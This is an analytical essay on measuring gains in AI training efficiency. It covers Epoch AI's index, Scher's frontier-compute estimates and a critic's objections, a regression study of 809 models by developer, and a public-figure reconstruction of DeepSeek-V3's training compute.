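A flatter slope means that less of the improvement in ability comes from extra compute and more from better recipes. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they estimated k from all models with known compute, the yearly gain fell to 2.7-fold. That method probably understates progress, because larger models also tend to have newer recipes, so the slope includes some of the recipes' effect. A simple regression on compute and release date gave a 20-fold yearly gain.

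### How much compute an index point is worth

Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian statistical method in November 2026. The new method gives a range of plausible abilities for each model and a probability for each part of that range. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about 1 point on average. The main benefit is that Epoch AI can now state how likely one model is to be better than another. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

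Before the revision, the 90% intervals that Epoch AI published for individual models' scores were typically 3 to 5 points wide. The interval for OpenAI's o1 ran from 140.9 to 143.7, and the one for o1-mini from 133.0 to 138.0. The intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were wider than o1's but narrower than o1-mini's. The new method calculates intervals differently, so current ones may be wider or narrower.

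The two models that fix the index's scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, let us convert points into compute. They are 20 points apart on the index. In the Rosetta Stone paper's units, GPT-5 is 0.84 above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.68 above the October version. With the average k, ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units, or 9 to 11 points. An interval of 3 to 5 points therefore corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 to 3.5 in compute. With the flatter Llama 3.1 slope, 5 points could correspond to a factor of as much as 5.7.

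If the errors in the two scores are independent, one model needs to lead by roughly 2 to 3.5 points before the 90% interval for the difference excludes zero. At 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, that lead corresponds to a 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold difference in compute. A 30% efficiency advantage would therefore usually be too small to detect with the index, even if both labs published their training compute, but a fivefold advantage would be clear.

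The intervals also leave out errors from how Epoch AI builds the index. Tim H (2026) describes one in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The new method cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies 22 points. The choice of 99.9% is a convention, although a model's other scores reduce its effect.

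Developers also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI offsets this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. It also mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. The Rosetta Stone paper compared ability estimates from benchmarks that leading labs report with estimates from those they do not. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers called it small, but at the average slope 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute.

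### Following the cheapest model at each level

Epoch AI's collection of estimates includes a much higher one by Scher, who avoided fitting a slope between ability and compute. To measure ability, Scher used the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The index was a plain average of ten benchmarks at the time. For compute, Scher used Epoch AI's estimates, with some corrections, and kept only those labelled "confident" or "likely".

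Scher set thresholds at every multiple of 5 from 5 to 65. The frontier for each threshold consists of the first model in the data to reach it, plus each later model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model that had. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates gives the yearly fall in compute needed to reach the threshold.

| Score reached | Yearly fall in compute | Models reaching the score | Models fixing the line | Period |
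|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16-fold | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023–Aug 2025 |
| 10 | 70-fold | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023–Apr 2024 |
| 15 | 11-fold | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 |
| 20 | 9-fold | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 |
| 25 | 210-fold | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024–Jul 2025 |
| 30 | 17-fold | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024–Sep 2025 |
| 35 | 26-fold | 30 | 5 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
| 40 | 17-fold | 22 | 6 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000-fold | 15 | 6 | Feb–Sep 2025 |
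| 50 | 2-fold | 10 | 2 | Aug–Sep 2025 |
| 55 | 11-fold | 6 | 2 | Aug–Sep 2025 |
| 60 | 6-fold | 3 | 2 | Aug–Sep 2025 |

Only one model determined the frontier at level 65, so that level has no line. The median for the other levels is 16-fold a year. Scher calculated a weighted average of the logarithms, which came to 57-fold, and rounded it to 60. Levels with more data got more weight, and levels of 50 or above got none.

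The extreme values come from converting changes over short periods into yearly rates. At level 45, the fitted line falls by a factor of about 330 in under seven months, which is a rate of 30,000-fold per year. Level 50 has only two models, released 36 days apart, and the second used about 7% less compute than the first. Published compute estimates are far too inaccurate for a 7% difference to be meaningful. Excluding only level 45 would lower the weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold.

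The early lines, for levels 5, 10, 15 and 20, all start from GPT-4, which scored 21.5. Starting from a model that far exceeds the target makes the later fall in compute look larger than it was. GPT-4 is the starting point because weaker models from before 2023 lacked either a score or a compute estimate. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3 and would have been a more natural starting point for level 5, but it had no compute estimate.

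Errors in compute estimates tend to push the result in the same direction. The method selects the model with the least compute, so one estimate that is far too low can set the line, while an estimate that is too high matters only if the model was the first to reach a level. Early versions of the analysis gave about 200-fold a year, largely because of incorrect entries for two models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. Scher found and fixed these entries by checking the models that most influenced the lines.

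Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B used about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP for training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, used 7.8 × 10^23 and scored higher. Both figures come from known parameter and token counts, and they imply an 11-fold reduction in training compute, equivalent to 47-fold a year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and produced about 60 million tokens during the tests, against 8.5 million for the older one, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute came from using more inference compute.

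The Rosetta Stone paper had tried nearly the same method in an appendix. The yearly rates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and the researchers considered them less reliable than their main result. As an example of how the method can fail, they noted that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If that difference counted as one month of progress, the yearly rate would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. Scher thought it odd to leave the direct method in an appendix for lack of data when the main method took its slope from just 12 models. That is a fair criticism of the 6-fold figure, but the direct method is still noisy.

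### Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 3 and the missing closed models

One critic thought that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, were responsible for Scher's high rates. Many people in the field believe that both were trained inefficiently and reached their scores by using a very large amount of compute. Catching up with such a model takes far less compute than its developer used. The critic proposed reporting the rate for catching up with these models separately from the rate for GPT, Claude or Gemini models, because a combined figure would not be accurate for either group.

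Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The falls at levels 30, 35 and 40, whose lines include neither model, were already 17-fold to 26-fold. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but pointed out that 57 to 44 is a large drop from removing two data points. Both agreed that the exact number was unreliable, and the critic preferred the median because outliers affect it less.

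The rerun shows that the high rates do not come from these two models alone, but other single models can still change the estimates greatly. When Scher removed one frontier model at a time and redrew the frontier, the yearly fall at level 10 ranged from 1.2-fold to 10 million-fold. At level 20, where eight models determine the line, it ranged from 8-fold to 33-fold.

When a line is fitted against time, differences in efficiency between labs show up as progress. Grok 3 is the starting point for level 45, and about a week after its release Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with perhaps a tenth of the compute. Scher did not believe that the field had become ten times more efficient in a week. The two labs had been training models with different efficiency at the same time. Whitfill made the same objection to the older regression.

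Small differences in score near a threshold can also distort the estimate. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, Grok 4 was the first model at level 50, and the fitted rate was 2.65 × 10^16-fold a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released months earlier and trained with far less compute, scored 49.9, and another 0.1 points would have kept Grok 4 off that frontier.

Missing closed models can also distort the lines. OpenAI's o1 appeared before Grok 3, scored in the same range and plausibly used less compute, but there was no good estimate of its compute. Including it could have removed Grok 3 from the frontier and made the line less steep. The critic expected missing models to make the estimated rate too low in most cases, presumably because some of them are efficient recent models that would extend the lines further down. The size of either effect is unknown without compute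 figures for these models.

The critic still thought the rates were too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have been trained to do well on the tests, and because test questions leak into training data over time. Another reason was the growth of reasoning models. Training compute used to be a reasonable proxy for the cost of reaching a capability, but reasoning models add a large cost each time they answer. Scher counted reasoning as real progress and argued that running costs are usually small in absolute terms, citing a study in which AI-developed cyberattacks cost about $24 per success. That argument may satisfy someone worried about misuse, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing training recipes, because two models with equal training compute can get different scores just by reasoning for different lengths of time.

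### The forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Epoch AI had estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and the critic ended their exchange by each predicting the smallest amount of training compute any model would have used to reach 65 a year later.

| | Central forecast (FLOP) | Fall from 3.8 × 10^24 | 80% interval (FLOP) |
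|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 20-fold | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Critic | 3 × 10^23 | 13-fold | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 |

The central forecasts differ by a factor of 1.6, despite the disagreement about method. The critic added that a test like this would overstate catch-up progress, so the two sides still disagreed about what the fall would mean.

The deadline passed without a clear answer. The forecasts refer to the ten benchmarks that made up the index in December 2025, but Artificial Analysis periodically replaces its benchmarks with harder ones. A score of 65 on a later version is therefore harder to reach than the 65 in the forecasts. Settling the question would require a small model's score on the December 2025 benchmarks and a reliable figure for its training compute.

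The closest public evidence is Magic's run from the same month, which used about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to match a later DeepSeek base model. That is about half the critic's central figure and slightly below Scher's. But the run produced only a base model, and a score of 65 also requires post-training. The result makes both forecasts look reasonable but doesn't show whether any finished model met them.

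Even a clean result might not have been very informative, because the critic's interval lies inside Scher's. If compute requirements had fallen only 3-fold, the rate Scher believed before doing the analysis, the answer would have been about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is outside the critic's interval but inside Scher's.

### Ho's judgement, and what a few months are worth

Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Ho's 2026 best guess was 10-fold, with an interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho, who worked on both the Rosetta Stone paper and the 2024 regression, gave little weight to any particular estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter.

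Ho also used a comparison that doesn't require identifying the models that reached each score with the least training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had about the same training compute as GPT-3 and scored much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From how other GPT models' scores rose with compute, Ho inferred a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. This is lower than the best guess of 10-fold, and it comes from one benchmark and one company. Ho was also uneasy about the 10-fold figure because it would compound to about a million-fold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems too much for changes in model design alone. Ho suspects that better data account for much of the rest.

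The range matters for comparing labs because they seldom release models on the same day. Three months of progress multiplies the field's efficiency by 1.8 if the annual improvement is 10-fold, by 1.2 if it is 2-fold, and by 2.7 if it is 50-fold. An analyst comparing two models released three months apart has to correct for the difference in dates, and the size of the correction is uncertain by more than a factor of 2. At Ho's central rate, a 30% efficiency advantage equals about six weeks of progress.

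## A study of 809 models that separates developers from compute

Fitting one line through models from many developers can make a difference between two labs look like progress over time, as happened with Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, addressed this by giving each major developer its own term in a regression on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They concluded that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers do, but that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Their data show that some developers differ by large factors, but not which leading American lab is ahead, and a 30% advantage is far too small to detect.

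### Where the scores and compute figures come from

Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face tested thousands of open-weight models under uniform conditions until March 2025. That leaderboard was missing all closed models and several of the largest open ones, so Mertens and colleagues added 87 models from a second leaderboard, run by the research group TIGER Lab. Developers reported some of the second leaderboard's scores themselves.

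The test was MMLU-Pro, a harder, 12,032-question version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. To build it, Wang, Ma and colleagues (*MMLU-Pro*, 2024) gave MMLU to eight small models and discarded every question that more than four answered correctly. They then added new science and mathematics problems and raised the number of answer options from four to ten, which makes guessing less likely to succeed.

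The filtering may have put some developers at a disadvantage. Four of the eight models were versions of Meta's Llama 2, and the others came from Google, Mistral and 01.AI. The new exam leaves out many questions that these models could answer, so they may score lower on it than equally able models from other developers. All eight were also early models, which could make later progress look faster than it was. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

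Mertens and colleagues estimated training compute with the rule of thumb C = 6 × N × D. Hugging Face lists parameters but not training tokens, so they collected token counts by hand from developers' web pages and papers. They found counts for 211 base models, and 770 of the models on the leaderboard are either one of these or a version fine-tuned from one, meaning it was trained further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Where the number of fine-tuning tokens was unknown, they gave the model the same token count as its base, which made little difference for the models with both counts. Because many of the 809 models share a base, they represent far fewer than 809 independent training runs.

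The leading closed labs don't publish parameter counts or training token counts for their models, so the study relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI. Mertens and colleagues considered this trade-off worthwhile because the study would otherwise have left out the leading models.

### From a test score to a compute factor

The regression has this form:

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

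Here y is the MMLU-Pro score as a fraction, after a correction for guessing, and C is training compute in FLOP. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. Log-odds have no upper limit: a score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1 and 88% has 2. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds.

The period term is the same for all models released in the same period, of which there are three, and it measures progress shared by the whole field. The developer term is the same for all models from one developer. Ten developers are named, and the rest are grouped as small, medium or large. The small developers are the baseline, so a positive developer term means better scores than theirs at equal compute. The remainder covers everything else about the individual model.

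Dividing a term by the slope, 0.789, and raising 10 to the result gives a compute-efficiency factor, M = 10^(term ÷ 0.789). This is the same formula as for parallel scaling curves, with log-odds as the measure of performance. DeepSeek's term, for example, is 0.282, so its factor is 10^(0.282 ÷ 0.789) = 10^0.357, or about 2.3.

The term for the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) is 0.692 relative to the first (October 2022 to September 2023), which corresponds to a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate is roughly 3.5-fold a year, well below Ho's best guess of 10-fold.

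But the term for the middle period is 0.702, slightly higher than for the last. The estimates therefore show efficiency rising nearly eightfold by early 2024 and then levelling off. This is more likely because people kept uploading new fine-tuned versions of old base models, which count as recent releases, than because the field stopped improving. The gain also varies widely with the sample. It is only 2.2-fold, and not statistically significant, among the 122 models from major developers, but 51-fold among the larger half of those models.

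Another problem is that the slope differs between small and large models. It is 1.096 for the smaller half of the major developers' models and 0.467 for the larger half, so a lead of 0.3 log-odds is equivalent to 1.9 times the compute among small models and 4.4 times among large ones. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the slope over time, but their estimates are imprecise and also compatible with a slope that nearly doubled. The developer estimates stayed about the same when the researchers used different logistic curves, finer time periods or a slightly different list of major developers.

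### How well the study measures each developer

The table converts the published coefficients for all 809 models. The ranges include the standard error of each developer's coefficient but not the uncertainty in the slope, which is fixed at 0.789.

| Developer | Coefficient | Standard error | Efficiency relative to small developers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |
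| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 | 1.0 to 23 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 | 2.0 to 19 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 | 2.3 to 22 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 | 0.2 to 390 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60.5 | 37 to 99 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 | 41 to 92 |

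On these figures, OpenAI could be anywhere from five times less efficient than a small developer to 550 times more efficient. The ranges for Anthropic and xAI are about as wide. All three labs' models are much larger than those of small developers, so the comparison depends on extending the slope across several factors of ten in compute. The slope's standard error is 0.192, which over 3.6 factors of ten comes to 0.69, OpenAI's entire standard error. Error in the slope probably explains the other two ranges as well. It would move all three labs up or down together, so much of it should cancel when they are compared with one another.

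The estimates for Microsoft and Nvidia seem much more precise, but their standard errors are probably too small. Mertens and colleagues used clustered standard errors, which allow for similarities among models from the same developer. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to the method, warns that it fails when a variable applies to only one cluster, as each named developer's term does here. The regression sets a developer's coefficient so that the remainders of its models average zero. The method estimates uncertainty from those same averages, so it misses most of the uncertainty about that developer. According to the guide, the resulting standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

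With a standard error five times as large, Microsoft's range would be 5 to about 700 instead of 37 to 99. The bottom of the range would still be well above 1, so the study is fairly good evidence that Microsoft's models score higher for their counted compute than those of small developers. The exact factor of 60.5 means little, and it partly reflects how compute is counted. Microsoft trained partly on text written by other models, and the count excludes the compute used to train those models.

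The slope is also uncertain. If it varied across its 95% range while Microsoft's coefficient stayed the same, the factor would be anywhere from 16 to about 2,500.

### Rankings that change with the sample

Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on the major developers alone, and then on the larger half of those developers' models. Each run gives a different comparison between the same labs:

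| Efficiency of the first developer relative to the second | All 809 models | 122 models from major developers | 61 larger models from major developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Meta | 0.5 | 0.96 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek and Qwen | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| xAI and OpenAI | 1.3 | 0.97 | 1.7 |

The same table of coefficients could be used to argue that DeepSeek wastes compute or that it uses compute efficiently, depending on which models are counted. In the full sample, Meta is twice as efficient as DeepSeek, and Qwen is three times as efficient. Among large models, DeepSeek is more than five times as efficient as either.

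A counting error probably contributes to DeepSeek's low position in the full sample. The study puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP implied by its active parameters. Mertens and colleagues appear to have counted all of its parameters. Correcting the figure would make DeepSeek-V3 look about 19 times as efficient. DeepSeek's average would rise by less, unless its other models have the same problem. Other developers' mixture-of-experts models may have it too.

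Nvidia's position is the least stable. In the runs restricted to major developers, it is the only company with models in the sample but no coefficient, which means it is the baseline for the others. Nvidia came first in the full sample, but among the larger models in the restricted runs, every other developer scores at least 2.0 log-odds higher. At that run's slope of 0.467, this gap is equivalent to a factor of more than 20,000 in compute. A difference of that size almost certainly comes from a few unusual models and is weak evidence of how well Nvidia trains models in general.

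### Two models from one developer

Mertens and colleagues still found large differences between models after accounting for compute, release period and developer. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. On their second test, a set of hard competition problems called MATH Level 5, the difference is 186-fold.

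Some of this spread has nothing to do with how well a developer pretrains its models. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B. The base version scored 35.4%, and the version Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 41.0%. Both used nearly the same training compute, but after the correction for guessing, the fine-tuned version is about 2.3 times as efficient by the study's formula. Models specialised for programming or mathematics would also look inefficient on a general exam.

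The spread also includes changes within a lab. Mertens and colleagues gave each developer a single term for the whole period, so the term for a lab that improved its methods between 2022 and 2025 roughly reflects its average over those years. The lab's early models then look worse than expected and its later ones better. The study had too few models per developer to estimate how the terms changed over time.

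They also calculated how much each factor contributes to the differences in scores across all the models. Large labs tend to train large models, so the share that compute appears to explain depends on whether compute or developer is added to the regression first. They therefore used a Shapley decomposition, which averages over every possible order. Compute explains 32% of the variation in the full sample, and developers explain 14% to 18%. The largest share, 47%, is specific to individual models, which makes it hard to estimate a developer's efficiency from a few releases.

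### What a 30% advantage looks like in the scores

Suppose one lab's recipe is 30% more efficient than another's, so that the second lab needs 1.3 times the compute to match it. The base-10 logarithm of 1.3 is 0.114, so the advantage is 0.114 of a tenfold increase in compute on a log scale. Multiplying by the slope of 0.789 gives 0.09 log-odds, which is about 2.2 percentage points near a score of 50% and 1.4 points near 80%. With the flatter slope for large models, the gain at 50% is 1.3 points.

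The differences between models from the same developer are much bigger. If these differences follow a bell curve, a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5 log-odds, or 12 percentage points near a score of 50%. The 30% advantage is less than a fifth of that standard deviation.

Averaging over many models reduces the noise, but slowly. Each lab would need about 235 models for a difference of 0.09 log-odds between two labs' averages to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The study has 122 from all ten major developers combined. Many of those are probably variants of the same base model, so even 235 might not be enough. A fivefold advantage corresponds to 0.55 log-odds, or 13 percentage points for scores near 50%, and would be significant with only about seven models from each lab.

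| Efficiency advantage | Log-odds | Points near a score of 50% | Models needed from each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 0.09 | 2.2 | 235 |
| 2-fold | 0.24 | 5.9 | 34 |
| 5-fold | 0.55 | 13 | 7 |

The estimated gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in the full sample is 1.2-fold. By the same arithmetic, with five models from each lab, the scatter alone would give that estimate a margin of error of about sixfold in either direction. Uncertainty about the compute of closed models would add to this.

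An analyst could avoid the scatter by comparing just two models, one from each lab, but the result would then depend more on details of the test, such as how its instructions are worded. Wang and colleagues tried 24 reasonable wordings for MMLU-Pro and found that they generally moved a model's score by around 2 points, and by 3.74 at most. MMLU-Pro is less sensitive to wording than the older MMLU, where scores usually moved by 4 to 5 points. Still, a 2-point change is about the size of the score difference expected from the 30% advantage, so a different wording could hide the advantage or make it look twice as large.

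The order of the answers also affects scores. *ABCD* (2026), a study of biases in multiple-choice tests, found that many models scored highest on MMLU-Pro when the answers were in their original order. Small changes in their position lowered scores substantially, which suggests that some models had learned patterns in the test itself.

Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers has a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 72.6% this way and 53.5% when it had to answer directly. By the study's formula, that gap is equivalent to about 14 times the training compute. For Llama 3 8B, the same change added 3.9 points, equivalent to about 1.9 times the compute.

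Any difference between the two leaderboards in this respect would therefore favour some developers over others. Mertens and colleagues say the TIGER Lab scores were either self-reported or produced to the same specification as Hugging Face's, with five worked examples in the prompt. But using five examples does not guarantee that the models reasoned in the same way, and developers who report their own scores have an incentive to choose favourable settings. The original MMLU-Pro results for Google's two Gemini 1.5 models used no examples at all.

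### The smallest model that reaches a given score

Mertens and colleagues also measured catch-up efficiency by finding the least training compute that any major developer's model had used to score at least 15% after the correction for guessing. At the start of the period, the model that used the least was Google's Flan-UL2, with 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. When they included small developers, the reduction was 8,000-fold.

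They attribute the 50-fold reduction about equally to shared progress and to Nvidia's advantage over Google. But *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes how Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a trained model with 15.6 billion parameters and retraining what was left. The figure of 10^21.4 FLOP would only cover training a model of Minitron's size on about 100 billion tokens, so it appears to include the retraining but not the training of the original model.

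Training the original model on about 1.3 trillion tokens, a modest amount by 2024, would have used as much compute as training Flan-UL2. If that compute counted in full, the saving might disappear. Leaving out that compute is reasonable for a developer who already has the larger model and wants a small one with little additional compute. But it misrepresents how efficiently Nvidia can train a model from scratch, and it probably inflates Nvidia's developer factor.

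### How much of the frontier is compute

The claim that compute explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance is based on two models. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2% after the correction for guessing, and the best in the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute.

These percentages depend on where the counting starts, because no amount of compute naturally corresponds to log-odds of zero. Counting compute from about 10^18 FLOP reproduces both percentages from the published coefficients. Counting from 10^22 FLOP would give about 52% and 81%. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short summary from the researchers' own group, repeats the 80% to 90% figure without this qualification.

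The change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 does not have this problem. The score rose by 2.5 log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, which is more than the whole increase. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI and Meta added 0.3. Individual model effects subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than OpenAI's average would predict for its size and Llama 2 70B scored higher than Meta's average would predict.

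That result depends on a 5,000-fold increase in training compute, and the figure for GPT-4.5's training compute is an outside estimate. If the true figure were a tenth of that estimate, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9. The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the data do not include inference compute. Mertens and colleagues report that adding these models makes progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, although compute remains the largest factor.

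From these results they infer that no company or country is likely to keep a lead in AI without better access to compute. To check how far their findings depended on guesses about closed models, they repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI estimates, which left 793 models. DeepSeek-V3 then replaced GPT-4.5 as the best model, with a score of 73.2%. Its lead over Llama 2 70B is 1.8 log-odds, and compute contributes 1.5 of that, or about 80%. (The paper's table gives the total as 2.5, which seems to be left over from the comparison with GPT-4.5.)

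The rerun uses the inflated compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, which weakens its apparent support for the original conclusion. That figure is about 80 times the compute used for Llama 2 70B, but the ratio falls to about four when only active parameters are counted. At the study's slope, a fourfold increase in compute contributes roughly 0.5 log-odds, or a little over a quarter of the improvement. With this correction, most of the improvement between these two models would come from better training methods and data, although a full correction would also have to recount the other mixture-of-experts models and fit the slope again.

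## DeepSeek-V3: working out one model's training compute from public figures

DeepSeek-V3 is one of the few strong models whose training compute outsiders can estimate well. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the model's parameters when it released V3 in December 2024, and its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the amount of training text, the type of chip and the chip time. These figures imply that the final training run used 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's measured efficiency depends on the model and the test used for comparison. Even against a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the compute-efficiency factor is about 6 on one measure of performance and about 50 on another.

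### Counting from parameters and tokens

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb C = 6 × N × D gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The rule of thumb leaves out most of the computation in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the full training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token for passages of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion under the rule. With the higher figure, the run comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 13% more. The same correction adds less than 1% for Llama 3.1 405B, so the rule makes V3 look slightly more compute-efficient relative to Llama than it is.

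Anyone can count the parameters in the published model, but the number of training tokens is known only from DeepSeek's own report. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, made this point in January 2025. If DeepSeek understated the token count, the compute estimate would be too low by the same proportion.

### Checking the estimate against chip-hours

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. An H800 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed throughout pretraining, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is 35% of that, a share known as utilisation.

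Zhao and colleagues measured 39% of peak during training. The difference comes from attention, which brings the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 39% of the same peak. They also report 44% for the same run, which counts attention operations that the model does not need.

DeepSeek also reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the reported total. Both figures come from DeepSeek, so the match shows only that its account is consistent. But DeepSeek could not have understated the token count by much without also understating the hours. Processing twice as many tokens in the same time would have required 78% of the chips' 16-bit peak, whereas Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found no sign of underreporting and said that the chip-hours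 were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the same answer. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because it depends on how the paper predicted the token count. The paper assumed about 20 tokens for each of the model's 671 billion parameters. Using only the 37 billion active parameters would have given 0.74 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the real number.

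Chip-hours give a much less reliable estimate if the token count is unknown. An early estimate in *Artemium's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, used 2.8 million chip-hours, a peak of 1.4 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, and an assumed utilisation of 40%. Those inputs give 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 1.7 times the figure from parameters and tokens. The H800s that DeepSeek used have a higher 8-bit peak of about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second. Correcting only the peak would have made the estimate worse, at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, because the run achieved far less than 40% of the 8-bit peak.

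### Why an 8-bit FLOP is cheaper

DeepSeek did most of V3's large multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit number format that is less precise than 16-bit formats, and kept the more sensitive steps in higher precision. The H800 multiplies 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but each multiplication adds the same amount to a FLOP count. V3's utilisation is 35% when measured against the H800's 16-bit peak, but 17% against its 8-bit peak. Epoch AI arrived at 23% because it assumed a slower version of the H800.

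The lower precision had little effect on loss. When DeepSeek trained smaller models at both precisions, their losses differed by less than 0.25%. But if the Transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted holds at V3's scale, a loss 0.25% higher is equivalent to training with about 15% less compute. DeepSeek would accept that for a large gain in speed, but an error of this size matters when the claimed difference between two labs is only 30%.

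Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that the gain in speed was less than twofold because only part of the computation used 8-bit numbers. The chips also had to exchange a lot of data. Most of V3's layers each have 256 specialised blocks of parameters, or "experts", and send each token to eight of them, usually on other chips. Epoch AI calculated that sending the tokens to their experts over the network between machines could have taken 11 days, not counting the return trip or the second half of each training step. All the transfers together could have taken longer than the 54-day run.

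DeepSeek avoided this by sending data while the chips were computing and by limiting each token to experts on at most four machines. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes the same difficulty for mixture-of-experts models in general. These models need far less arithmetic per token than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but they still move a lot of data. Cutting FLOP tenfold can therefore reduce chip time by much less.

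### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek calculated V3's widely reported training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those chip-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

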